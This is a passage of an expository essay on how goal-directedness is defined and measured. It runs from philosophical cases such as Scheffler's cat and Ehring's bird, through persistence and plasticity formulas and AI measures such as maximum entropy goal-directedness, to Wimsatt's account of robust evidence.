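David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested a more tolerant account of dispositions, which requires only that the object would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. Tugby counts it among the more promising recent proposals. Imagine 1,000 situations in which a mouse comes out of the hole. The cat catches it in 780, the mouse escapes in 210, and in the other 10 someone arrives with salmon. If half is a suitable proportion, the cat meets the requirement despite the salmon cases. The proposal therefore deals fairly well with goals that a system would drop only in rare circumstances. But we still have to decide which situations to include, and critics have argued that this proposal too risks becoming trivial.

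### Scheffler's cat and the bowl of cream

Scheffler also used his cat to question whether we know what an animal is after. If nothing comes out of the mousehole, the cat's crouching there fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also seems to fit the goal of catching a bird. Asking what the cat would do doesn't settle the matter, because it would go after a bowl of cream as well as a mouse if either appeared. By that standard, the cat is crouching at the mousehole in order to get cream. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

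The best reply is that the behaviour has to make a difference to the end. Crouching at the hole improves the cat's chances with mice and does nothing for its chances with cream. Some invented figures make the contrast clear. They give the number of successes in 100 occasions on which the thing in question appears:

| Possible end | Cat crouches at the hole | Cat lies on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a mouse from the hole | 60 | 5 |
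| Catching a vole from the hole | 60 | 5 |
| Reaching a bowl of cream in the room | 100 | 100 |

This rules out the cream as the goal, but it doesn't rule out the vole. Crouching helps equally with mice and voles, and the cat would chase either. Perhaps the goal is to catch any small animal that comes out, or perhaps the cat wants a mouse and would take a vole as second best. Catching a mouse and catching any small animal are *coinciding ends*, different ends that a system reaches together in every condition tested, like the cheese and the corner in the mazes described earlier. Seeing the cat crouch more won't show which one is the goal.

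Tugby argues that for Braithwaite and his successors the problem goes beyond evidence. His example is a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and there seems to be a fact about which he wanted. If a goal is something beyond behaviour, the parents merely lack evidence of that fact. But if a goal consists in behaviour and the behaviour fits all three, there is no such fact, which is a flaw in the theory.

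### A bird that wounds but never kills

Ehring described a bird of prey that tries to kill its prey but systematically misses its aim and generally wounds it instead. An observer who went by the outcome would conclude that the bird's goal was to wound. More observations wouldn't correct the mistake, because the bird would go on wounding. If it wounds in 95 of every 100 attacks, Manley and Wasserman's test also identifies wounding as the goal.

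But persistence requires compensating for perturbations, not just producing a regular result. Suppose the bird meets an unusually frail animal. The frailty is a perturbation with respect to wounding, since a blow of the usual force would kill. A bird that persisted towards wounding would strike more gently. If Ehring's bird strikes just as hard and the frail animal dies, it was not persisting towards wounding. We can also watch what the bird does after wounding an ordinary animal. If it turns and attacks again, that suggests wounding wasn't its goal.

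This reply works because Ehring's bird merely misses. A system that compensates perfectly but towards the wrong end is a harder case. Bedau observes that if all persistent systems had goals, a malfunctioning one would be directed towards the wrong goal. A thermostat might have a dial that points to 20 degrees and a bent sensor that makes it hold the room at 17. The heating comes on when someone opens a window and goes off when a crowd comes in, so the room stays at 17. The thermostat persists robustly towards 17 degrees, yet many people would say that its goal is 20 and that it is faulty. A defender of Nagel can accept that the goal is 17, whatever the maker wanted, but must then say that the thermostat is working perfectly and just doesn't do what its owner wants.

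### Goals as inner representations

Frederick Adams and Roger Faber, who accepted much of the feedback theory, tried to repair it by requiring the system to contain a representation of its goal. In Adams's version, the feedback involves a representation of the target and doesn't depend on a signal from the target. His example was the thermostat, whose dial represents the temperature it is meant to reach. On this view, the faulty thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees because its dial is set to 20. Missing objects are also less of a problem, because a scientist can represent an element that doesn't exist, and a salmon's nervous system could represent a stream that has dried up.

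Tugby doubts that a thermostat represents anything, except in the sense that people can read its dial. That sense doesn't help, because it makes the goal depend on the people reading the dial. He also suspects that the repair gives up what Nagel wanted. To represent something that doesn't exist, a system needs *intentionality*, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Philosophers have often taken intentionality to distinguish minds from everything else, and it may itself be a purposive notion.

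Okasha is more hopeful. He points out that cognitive scientists already ascribe representations to parts of an organism that have no conscious thoughts, and that philosophers have made progress in explaining what such ascriptions mean. A system might hold an inner state that stands for the goal, compare it with its actual state, and act to change the actual state. Some animal behaviour does work this way. Embryos are a much less certain case, because something in a tadpole, presumably its genome, would have to represent the adult frog.

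If having a goal requires representing it, persistence can mislead. Okasha cites the hunting behavior of *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders. A *Portia* will take a detour around an obstacle even when this means losing sight of its prey, and it seems to study the ground before it sets off. Experiments showed that the spider chose its direction at each moment by the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of view. This rule led it along the most direct path without any route planning, so an observer who inferred a plan from the detour would have been wrong.

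Okasha doesn't claim that representation will cover every case. If it doesn't, he thinks we should conclude that the processes people call goal-directed have no common nature, and seem alike because they all remind us of a person with an aim.

### Goals as powers

Tugby prefers to stop trying to define goals in other terms. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and many philosophers now regard such dispositions as real properties, or *powers*, that are directed at outcomes whether or not those outcomes occur. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a power of this kind, which complex systems have and which shows itself in plastic and persistent behavior. On this view, the dog can have the goal of getting out even though it never does.

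The repaired version of Nagel's theory says the dog has the goal of leaving because it would go through an open door, but Tugby thinks the goal explains why it would go through. He asks what could make the statement about the open door true if the dog didn't already have a goal, and finds no clear answer that avoids purposive terms. A follower of Nagel might answer that the dog's nerves and muscles make it true. That seems right, but it is compatible with Tugby's view, since he allows that a power may rest on lower-level powers. Tugby and the follower of Nagel still disagree about whether a description of nerves and muscles would leave out the goal.

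The power account explains failure better than persistence does, but it has trouble with impossible goals. It's hard to see how anything could have the power to do the impossible, and Tugby concedes that the matter isn't clear. He also treats patterns of behaviour, actual and hypothetical, as evidence of goals and not as what goals consist of, so an observer who adopts his theory still has to infer a system's goal from its behaviour.

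### Direction by an external field

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, explains goal-directedness by something outside the system. In his *field theory*, a goal-directed thing is a small entity guided by a larger physical structure, or field, that surrounds it. A torpedo follows the sound spreading from a ship, and a bacterium follows a chemical gradient towards food. Young sea turtles appear to imprint on the earth's magnetic field near the beach where they hatch, and adults use the field to return there to breed. If a current carries a turtle far off course, it can find its way again because the field extends there too.

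McShea calls persistence and plasticity the signature behaviours of goal-directed systems, but he does not offer necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal. He also makes the empirical claim that all known goal-directed systems have this structure of an entity inside a field. He accepts that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to a small degree. Such a counterexample does little damage to his theory, which treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

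This explains well how a system can succeed from many starting points, but it does less to identify the goal. McShea himself notes that the effect of a field depends on what is in it. A restaurant's neon sign draws hungry drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote keeps away from both. The same magnetic field leads turtles to different beaches, depending on where they hatched. So something in the driver, the moth or the turtle must help determine which end is the goal. Similarly, a decoy flare gives off heat just as an engine does, so we can't tell from the heat alone whether a missile that follows the flare has reached its goal or made a mistake.

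### Norms of correct and mistaken action

Mistakes are central to another group of accounts. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, hold that goal-based explanations must allow for error, because saying that a system has goals assumes it might not achieve them. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, build a theory of goal-directedness on this point. They take Nagel's formula, in which a part's function is what it contributes to a goal, and add that the system must act on its surroundings and that its actions can be correct or mistaken. An action is correct if it happens when the organism needs it, in the right place and to the right extent.

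Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. A clot should form when a blood vessel is injured, but platelets, the cell fragments that start the process, can't detect injury itself. They respond to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*. It usually accompanies an injury, but either can occur without the other. A clot may then form when it shouldn't and block an artery, or fail to form when it should and let the patient bleed.

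Hill and colleagues can say that clotting is directed at stopping blood loss, because that is the standard by which a clot in a healthy artery is a mistake. An observer who looked only at what platelets reliably respond to might say instead that clotting is directed at the marker. The approach of Hill and colleagues also suggests that Ehring's bird attacks its prey to get food. A bird that only wounds its prey goes hungry, so its attacks have failed.

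A standard based on survival may identify a behaviour's benefit rather than its goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that one can establish this with artificial lamps. Okasha thinks the benefit is probably avoiding predators. If a lamp led the plankton to a depth where the light was right but predators were numerous, the movement would succeed by Wright's standard and be a mistake by the standard of survival. Hill and colleagues accept that not every goal concerns survival, and they set out to describe goal-directed activity without deciding whether the organism "has a goal". Their account can therefore explain what makes an action go wrong without identifying the plankton's goal.

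### When a reward loses its value

Psychologists who study animals often use "goal-directed" in a stricter sense. For them, an insect that flies towards a light by instinct is not goal-directed, though Nagel would have said it was. Okasha describes two criteria proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to the causal link between action and outcome.

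Dickinson illustrates the former with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter *devalues* the food by conditioning, for example by making the rat ill after it eats the food elsewhere, and then gives the rat access to the lever again. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson classes the pressing as a habit. Suppose two rats each press 20 times a minute before the food is devalued, and afterwards one presses 4 times a minute and the other 19. The drop suggests that the first rat had been pressing for the food. The other rat's pressing does not seem to depend on whether it wants the food. It is best to withhold the food during this test, because a rat that tastes it again might learn during the test that pressing has a bad result.

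The rat with the habit could still be very persistent. It might climb over a barrier in front of the lever, or find its way back if we set it down in another corner. Each time it would reach the lever and, if the apparatus were switched on, get the food. These tests change the rat's starting point or route. Devaluation changes only how much the rat values the food, so it can reveal a difference that tests of persistence miss.

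The same method could be tried on Scheffler's cat. If cream had made the cat ill, it would no longer go after a bowl of cream, but we would have no reason to expect it to leave the mousehole. If mice had made it ill and it then stopped crouching there, we would have evidence that it had been crouching to get mice. This test addresses the problem of evidence more directly than asking what the cat would chase. It doesn't supply the definition that Nagel wanted, because Dickinson's criterion uses the word "goal" and a missile or a kidney has no likes or dislikes to alter.

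Continued pressing counts against the claim that the rat is now pressing to get food it wants, but it doesn't show that the rat never had that goal, since the habit may have grown out of it. It is also unclear whether an animal must pass both of Dickinson's tests to act on a goal. To meet the causal criterion, an animal must be able to learn that food which used to follow one action now follows another. Dickinson argues that rats can do this. Okasha objects that an animal might act on something like a desire without being able to learn such a change. He would instead count behaviour as goal-directed in this sense when it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires, though he admits that this standard is vaguer and will always require some judgement.

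## How is persistence measured, and what must be known first?

Dickinson's tests sort actions into goal-directed ones and habits. But Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and give formulas for persistence and plasticity. Unlike Braithwaite and Nagel, they don't try to define it. Their formulas are for systems that people already agree have goals, and whoever uses them must first say where the goal is.

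### Counting moves towards a goal

Their formula for persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

*N* is the number of moves something makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would bring it closer. On an open line, half of all random moves go the right way, so *R* is 0.5. Subtracting *R* from *G*/*N* removes the successes expected from luck. Dividing by 1 − *R* sets the scale, so that something that always moves closer scores 1 and something that moves at random scores about 0.

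*R* depends on the surroundings. In the corner of a grid, every available move may lead towards the goal, so even a random mover would always move towards it. *R* is then 1 and *P* is undefined. *R* also has to allow for influences we aren't trying to measure. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, light is interference when we measure its pursuit of food, and vice versa. So the correction for chance depends on which goal we have chosen.

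The formula doesn't require disturbing the system. Lee and McShea reason that what matters after a disturbance is whether the system heads for the goal from wherever it ends up, so they count moves from every point it visits. This makes *P* easy to calculate, but a high value is weak evidence of how the system would behave at a barrier it never met.

Plasticity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{S}$$

where *S* is the slope of the best-fitting line on a graph of path length against starting distance. Earlier writers asked whether a system reaches its goal from various starting points. But on a line or a flat surface with nothing to repel it, even a random wanderer gets there eventually, so Lee and McShea ask how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows. If each extra metre of distance adds one metre of path, *Q* is 1. If it adds four metres, *Q* is 0.25.

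One number can be high while the other is low. Someone who moves towards a goal in tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring them slightly closer, has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly drifts but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

### Bacteria and a hidden heat source

Lee and McShea first applied the formulas to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel. The concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily along the channel from *x* = 1022 to *x* = 0. The bacteria swim in straight runs and occasionally tumble into a random new direction. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and counted a move as good if *x* had fallen.

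Between *x* = 500 and *x* = 600, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were good, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was around 0.04 along most of the channel, so the bacteria made only about two more good moves per hundred than expected by chance. At the two ends, it was −0.008 and 0.157, which Lee and McShea attribute to the way they filtered the recordings.

To calculate plasticity, they needed a place for the paths to end. They "arbitrarily designated" a line at *x* = 300 as the goal, found a slope of 1.401, and so obtained a plasticity of 0.714. A second line at *x* = 100 gave a slope of 1.994 and a plasticity of 0.502. The concentration has no peak at either line, and the bacteria could swim straight across both. The formula still produced a value for each, because all it needs is a set of paths that reach the line. The higher value for *x* = 300 shows that the bacteria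 took more direct paths to that line. It is no reason to think that the line was their goal. (Lee and McShea used only the paths that reached the line in time, so failures did not lower either value.)

The attractant in this channel was also one that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, yet the bacteria moved towards it. If it had been sugar, the same movements would have brought them to food, so their persistence towards the attractant and towards food would have been the same.

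In the other demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden beneath a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 inches drawn on it. The person started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until it was over the source, and did this 40 times with the source in different places. Between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves were good and *R* was 0.379, which gives

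$$P = \frac{0.654 - 0.379}{1 - 0.379} \approx 0.44$$

At distances of up to 12 units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so *Q* was 0.176, though the paper's discussion gives 0.181. Lee and McShea warn against concluding that people are more persistent and less plastic than bacteria, because the two tasks were so different.

On average, the person first felt warmth 3.9 units from the source. Farther away there was no warmth to follow, yet persistence was still above zero on average. Lee and McShea attribute this to the person seeing the edges of the plate and tending to turn back towards unexplored ground, where the source often happened to be. Their *R* accounted for edges that blocked a move, but not for the person choosing to avoid the edges. A positive score for an end therefore does not show that the end guided the movement.

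Lee and McShea say that the measurer has to know where the goal is, and that no value of *P* or *Q* can by itself identify a system as goal-directed.

### A coin against a wall

Imagine a character in a video game that makes 100 moves along a corridor, 80 to the right and 20 to the left. A coin lies against the wall at the right-hand end. With *R* at 0.5, its persistence towards the coin is

$$P = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

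Its persistence towards the wall is also 0.6, because *G*, *N* and *R* are the same as for the coin. Plasticity is also the same, since every path to the coin is a path to the wall. Neither measure distinguishes the two goals here, which illustrates Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help us tell whether the character is pursuing the coin or the wall, because its measured persistence is 0.6 towards both. If the moves are independent, 100 of them give a standard error of about 0.08, and 10,000 would reduce it to about 0.008, but the two estimates would still be equal.

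If someone now moves the coin to the far left and the character again makes 80 of its 100 moves to the right, its persistence is still 0.6 towards the wall but −0.6 towards the coin. This is a *separating test*, in which ends that used to coincide no longer do, so that a system can reach only one of them or must choose between them. The formula gives the two ends different values once the coin has been moved, but someone must first have thought of the coin and the wall as different candidates.

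### Basins and targets

AI researchers have their own accounts of goal pursuit. One of these, Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), restates persistence in terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any point in a large set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target configuration set*, and it keeps this tendency despite perturbations along the way. The basin and the perturbations together correspond to a perturbation range. The system is more robust if it withstands larger perturbations and more kinds of them.

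Flint counts a ball in a valley, the case that troubled Nagel, as an optimizing system, though a weak one. If we add a robot that lifts the ball over any barrier in its way, the ball and robot together form a more robust optimizing system.

Another of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and adjusts it repeatedly to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while it is running, the program still arrives at about 1.414. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, which is too generous. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the program settles at −1.414, which makes (*x*² − 2)² just as small. Whether the program persisted through that change depends on the target set we chose, because −1 is outside the basin if the set contains only 1.414 and inside it if the set contains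 both roots.

In the corridor, "touching the coin" and "touching the wall" both qualify as target sets as long as the coin lies against the wall. Flint's definition also covers untested configurations, including those with the coin elsewhere, so the two sets may have different basins. But an observer who has seen only the original layout can't tell whether they do.

### Is it an agent or a device?

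Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a list of possible goals. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we treat things as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict them. Physics is enough to predict a falling stone, but a program that plays Go is very hard to describe number by number and easy to describe as trying to win.

They turned this idea into a calculation that compares two explanations of an object's path around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the object is a *device*, it reacts in a set way to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. If it is an *agent*, it is heading for one of the balloons, and at each step it takes a best move towards that balloon with some fixed probability. The two explanations start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards whichever made the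 observed path more likely.

The table gives each explanation's score for several paths. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the explanation gave to the path, so lower is better.

| Path of the object | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
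| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The calculation classified the object that turned at walls as a device. The four balloons were the only goals on Orseau and colleagues' list, so the calculation compared a rule about walls with the pursuit of balloons. It did not consider the goal of avoiding walls, although they note that one might be tempted to say the object wants to avoid them.

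We can use their formulas to see what happens when two goals on the list coincide. Say that the object is already moving right along a narrow corridor and makes ten more moves to the right, with the red and green balloons ahead of it and the other two behind. If its goal is red, the probability of those ten moves is 1/11, averaged over all the degrees of reliability that the object might have. It is also 1/11 if the goal is green, and almost zero for the balloons behind. The average over the four goals is therefore about 1/22. The device explanation, which has to allow for many possible reactions, gives the path a probability of 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is then

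$$\frac{1/22}{1/22 + 1/286} \approx 0.93$$

Red and green share that 0.93 equally, so the calculation strongly supports the claim that the object has a goal but favors neither red nor green. The same thing happened in the published experiments. For part of one path, the object seemed to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one, but the calculation did not yet show which of the others was more likely.

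Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that needs no short list of goals, because it covers every goal a computer program could specify. It gives shorter programs more weight at the outset, so if the coin and the wall fit the path equally well, any preference between them comes only from those starting weights.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A later measure also uses prediction but doesn't require a rival device explanation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. They express the goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome.

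Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The calculation begins with a set of imaginary mice, one for each level of success at getting cheese. Each behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, so that we assume nothing else about it. ("Entropy" is a measure of this randomness.) For a single choice like this one, an imaginary mouse chooses direction *d* with a probability proportional to

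$$e^{\beta U(d)}$$

where *U*(*d*) is the utility of going that way. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more reliably.

We then look for the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it is the mouse that also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, for which β is about 0.69. Its predictions earn an average log probability of

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

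Someone who gave each direction a probability of one half would earn ln 0.5, or about −0.69. MEG is the difference:

$$-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

The numbers are the same for the character in the corridor. It goes right 80 per cent of the time, so its MEG is 0.19 for both the coin and the wall. If we put the coin on the left in half the trials and the character still goes right 80 per cent of the time, its MEG for the wall stays at 0.19. Its MEG for the coin falls to 0, because the character now goes towards the coin exactly half the time.

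Putting the coin on the left in every trial would be a mistake, because MEG gives the same score for reliably avoiding something as for reliably seeking it. The coin would score 0.19 again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance could correct this.

### When nobody knows the utility function

MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to cases in which we have only a class of possible utility functions. They calculate MEG for each function in the class and take the highest score. If the class contains only the coin and the wall, the result is 0.19, because both score 0.19. In a wider class, a computer search might return the coin, the wall or some mixture of the two, since all of them predict the moves equally well.

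If the candidate goals don't tie, the narrowest one that fits the behavior tends to score highest. Suppose an agent can open any of four doors, gets the same reward behind doors A and B, and always opens A. If we assume it wants the reward, our best prediction gives A and B a probability of one half each, so the MEG is ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 0.69. If we assume it wants what is behind door A in particular, we predict every choice with certainty, and the MEG is about 1.39. Yet the agent may care only about the reward and have no reason to switch doors.

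MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a simulated grid called Cliff World, where an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. They examined the best policy for regions one, two, three and four squares long. As the region grew, MEG for the actual reward fell, because more policies would do well on it by accident. The maximum score across the class stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region and so appeared strongly directed at those squares alone.

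A system can also score higher for a means than for the end it serves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an intermediate state accounts for the whole connection between a system's choices and a later outcome, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome, provided that we allow every utility function over each. They welcome this result because it means people can find signs of goal pursuit without looking far into the future. The result is less helpful for identifying what the system is ultimately pursuing.

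The choice of variables matters even more. If the class may include utility functions over the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over states of the world instead of actions. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. If we leave out a variable that the system's goal depends on, its score may be misleadingly low.

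They suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, whereas a spurious one may fit only the conditions already observed. MEG doesn't test for this, since it measures prediction only under the conditions in which the system runs.

### Is the answer in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their arguments is that we can always make a goal more specific. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. A mouse may want any cheese, this piece of cheese or just an end to its hunger. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from a version of it with an added condition. They also hold that a score such as MEG measures only how well a model fits a system.

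This is right about the question "What is its goal?" if we have only the scores, but it is less convincing about the question "How persistently does it move towards the coin?" Anyone who counts the character's moves and uses the same *R* will get 0.6, whatever they believe about its goals. The score depends on which end we choose and, once we have chosen it, on what the system does.

Looking inside a system doesn't remove the need for candidate goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they grant the classifier may have been at fault. Even if it had succeeded, it would only have sorted networks between two tasks the researchers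 named beforehand.

### Ability and pursuit

A low score can also mean that a system has the goal but lacks the skill to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to separate having a goal from having the skill to reach it. The researchers first measure what a system can do in controlled conditions. They then work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities and compare the system's actual behaviour with it.

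The problem arises in newer work on language models that choose moves in a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the share of an agent's moves that are optimal for reaching a given goal. That share fell as the grid grew and as obstacles became denser, while distance from the goal mattered mainly in larger grids. An agent that does worse in a large, cluttered grid may still be pursuing the goal but navigating badly. If a coin lay against a wall, the score also couldn't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall, because a move that is optimal for reaching the coin is also optimal for reaching the wall beside it.

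## When is the evidence for a claim robust?

A persistence score can't show whether a character in a corridor is pursuing the coin or the wall beside it, so we need other kinds of evidence. If they all point to the coin, that conclusion seems better supported than it would be by any one of them alone. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) explains why such agreement deserves trust and when it doesn't, and most later work on the subject starts from that paper.

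### Wimsatt's procedure

Wimsatt describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Approach the same thing by several independent means, such as different senses, instruments, experiments or models.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across the results.
3. Find the scope of the agreement and the conditions on which it depends.
4. Explain any cases in which the agreement fails.

Two thermometers can illustrate the steps. A mercury thermometer works because liquid expands as it warms, and an infrared thermometer measures the radiation that a surface gives off. Suppose both show 80 degrees for the water in a steel pan. Their agreement has a limited scope, because mercury freezes at about −39 degrees. It also fails if we point the infrared thermometer at the polished side of the pan. The thermometer might show 30 degrees there, although the steel is about as hot as the water, because polished metal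 gives off much less radiation than water at the same temperature. So the failure is no reason to doubt that the pan is hot, and we learn from it that the infrared thermometer can misread polished metal.

Requiring agreement can hide something real if the last step is skipped. To get clearer satellite pictures of Mars, scientists combined many images, which strengthened features that stayed in place and averaged out random specks. This also removed Mars's moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, and Wimsatt reports that they adjusted the program to bring it back.

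Wimsatt's reason for trusting agreement comes from the statistical theory of reliability. Suppose that an argument has *m* steps and that each step goes wrong with probability $p_0$, independently of the others. The probability that every step is right is

$$(1-p_0)^m$$

With 20 steps and a 5 per cent chance of error at each, that is only about 36 per cent. But if *m* independent arguments each lead to the same conclusion, the probability that they all go wrong is

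$$p_0^{\,m}$$

For three arguments that each go wrong one time in five, that is 0.2³, or 0.008.

The probability that the conclusion is false also depends on how likely the conclusion was to begin with. Suppose three independent methods always detect a thing if it exists, and each wrongly reports it one time in five if it doesn't. If the thing had an even chance of existing beforehand, three positive reports raise that to over 99 per cent. If it had only a 1 per cent chance, they raise it to about 56 per cent. The methods also have to be reasonably good. Eronen cites Calcott's point that adding more methods doesn't help if each is right less than half the time.

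### Thirteen ways of counting molecules

Philosophers' standard example of robust evidence is an argument for the existence of atoms. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts that the physicist Jean Perrin pointed out in 1913 that thirteen distinct ways of measuring Avogadro's number agreed. Avogadro's number, about 6 × 10²³, is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. Nobody could count molecules directly, so physicists measured something else and used a theory to calculate the number from it. One method relied on the jiggling of microscopic grains in water, another on the scattering of sunlight that makes the sky blue, and another on the helium that radium produces.

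If there were no molecules, there would be no obvious reason for these calculations to give similar answers. Suppose that each of the other twelve methods would then have had a one-in-ten chance of landing near the result of the first. The chance that all twelve would do so is one in a trillion. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but even with one in two, the chance is only 1 in 4,096. If molecules exist and the theories are roughly right, we should expect the answers to agree.

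We may multiply the chances in this way only if the methods would go wrong separately. Suppose that all thirteen calculations had used the same faulty value for some physical constant. Their answers could then have agreed closely and all been wrong, so their agreement on that value would have been no coincidence. (Independence of this kind has nothing to do with Nagel's requirement that a system's state variables be independent, which concerns the values that parts of the system could take.)

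### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt uses the term *illusory robustness* for cases where people wrongly take methods to be independent. His main example comes from a dispute over group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. By the late 1970s, biologists had built various mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would seldom matter in nature. The agreement was more impressive because some of the biologists were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical.

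Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it could overwhelm opposing individual selection. He went back to twelve of the models and found five simplifying assumptions that many of them shared. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. According to Wimsatt, each of the five was unrealistic and by itself made group selection look weaker.

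Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, and five models made them all. Any two of the twelve models therefore shared at least one assumption, because two sets of three drawn from five must overlap. So no two models were fully independent in their assumptions, however much they differed in other ways. Wimsatt blames this on biologists' common habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. The beetle results show that the models' agreement was poor evidence that group selection is rare in the wild, though they don't show that it is common there.

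An error can also recur within a single method. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes that biologists called mesosomes. According to Schupbach, experimenters later found that mesosomes appeared only with some preparation methods, and concluded that the preparation had produced them. More micrographs of samples prepared in the original way would have kept showing mesosomes.

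### How different must the methods be?

Real methods are seldom fully independent, and Schupbach argues that scientists don't need them to be. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw that pollen grains in water moved constantly and irregularly. He wondered whether this was peculiar to one plant, but the pollen of other plants moved too. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved, so the motion was not a sign of life. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued, though it varied with particle size and the liquid's temperature. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained that moving molecules in the liquid caused the motion.

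Brown's experiments with pollen and with minerals had much in common, including the water and the way he suspended the particles. If either of these shared features had misled him in one experiment, it would probably have misled him in the other, so by a strict standard of independence the minerals hardly counted as a new method. Yet physicists treated the two experiments as different in a way that mattered, and Schupbach thinks they were right.

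Schupbach proposes instead that a new method counts as different if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods could not. Lehtinen quotes the full definition in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. It requires the results to fit into a sequence where each one discriminates between the hypothesis and some remaining rival. The minerals ruled out life as the cause, but not water. Experiments with other liquids could rule out water.

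This standard is useful for goal attributions too. If an experimenter moves the walls of the mouse's maze, the trials can rule out that the mouse has merely learned one sequence of turns. Ruling out the corner as its goal requires a test that separates the cheese from the corner, but that test can keep everything else the same as in the earlier trials.

### Different things called robust

In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) distinguishes four notions of robustness and warns against assuming that the merits of one also apply to another. The examples below are simple illustrations.

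| Kind of robustness | What varies | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | The assumptions used to analyse the data | The conclusion drawn from the data | Schooling still appears to raise wages when an economist also allows for age |
| Derivational | The assumptions of a theoretical model | The result derived from the model | Several models of fish populations predict the same effect of fishing |
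| Measurement | The instruments or procedures | The measured value | Different methods give the same value for Avogadro's number |
| Causal | The background conditions | The relationship between cause and effect | A drug lowers blood pressure in both old and young patients |

Suppose an economist analyses one survey in forty ways and finds each time that schooling raises wages. The agreement is useful because it shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on one choice of method. But Perrin's argument, that so many results could hardly all be wrong by coincidence, doesn't apply here, because all forty analyses use the same answers from the same people. If graduates exaggerated their pay in the survey, every analysis may overstate the benefit of schooling.

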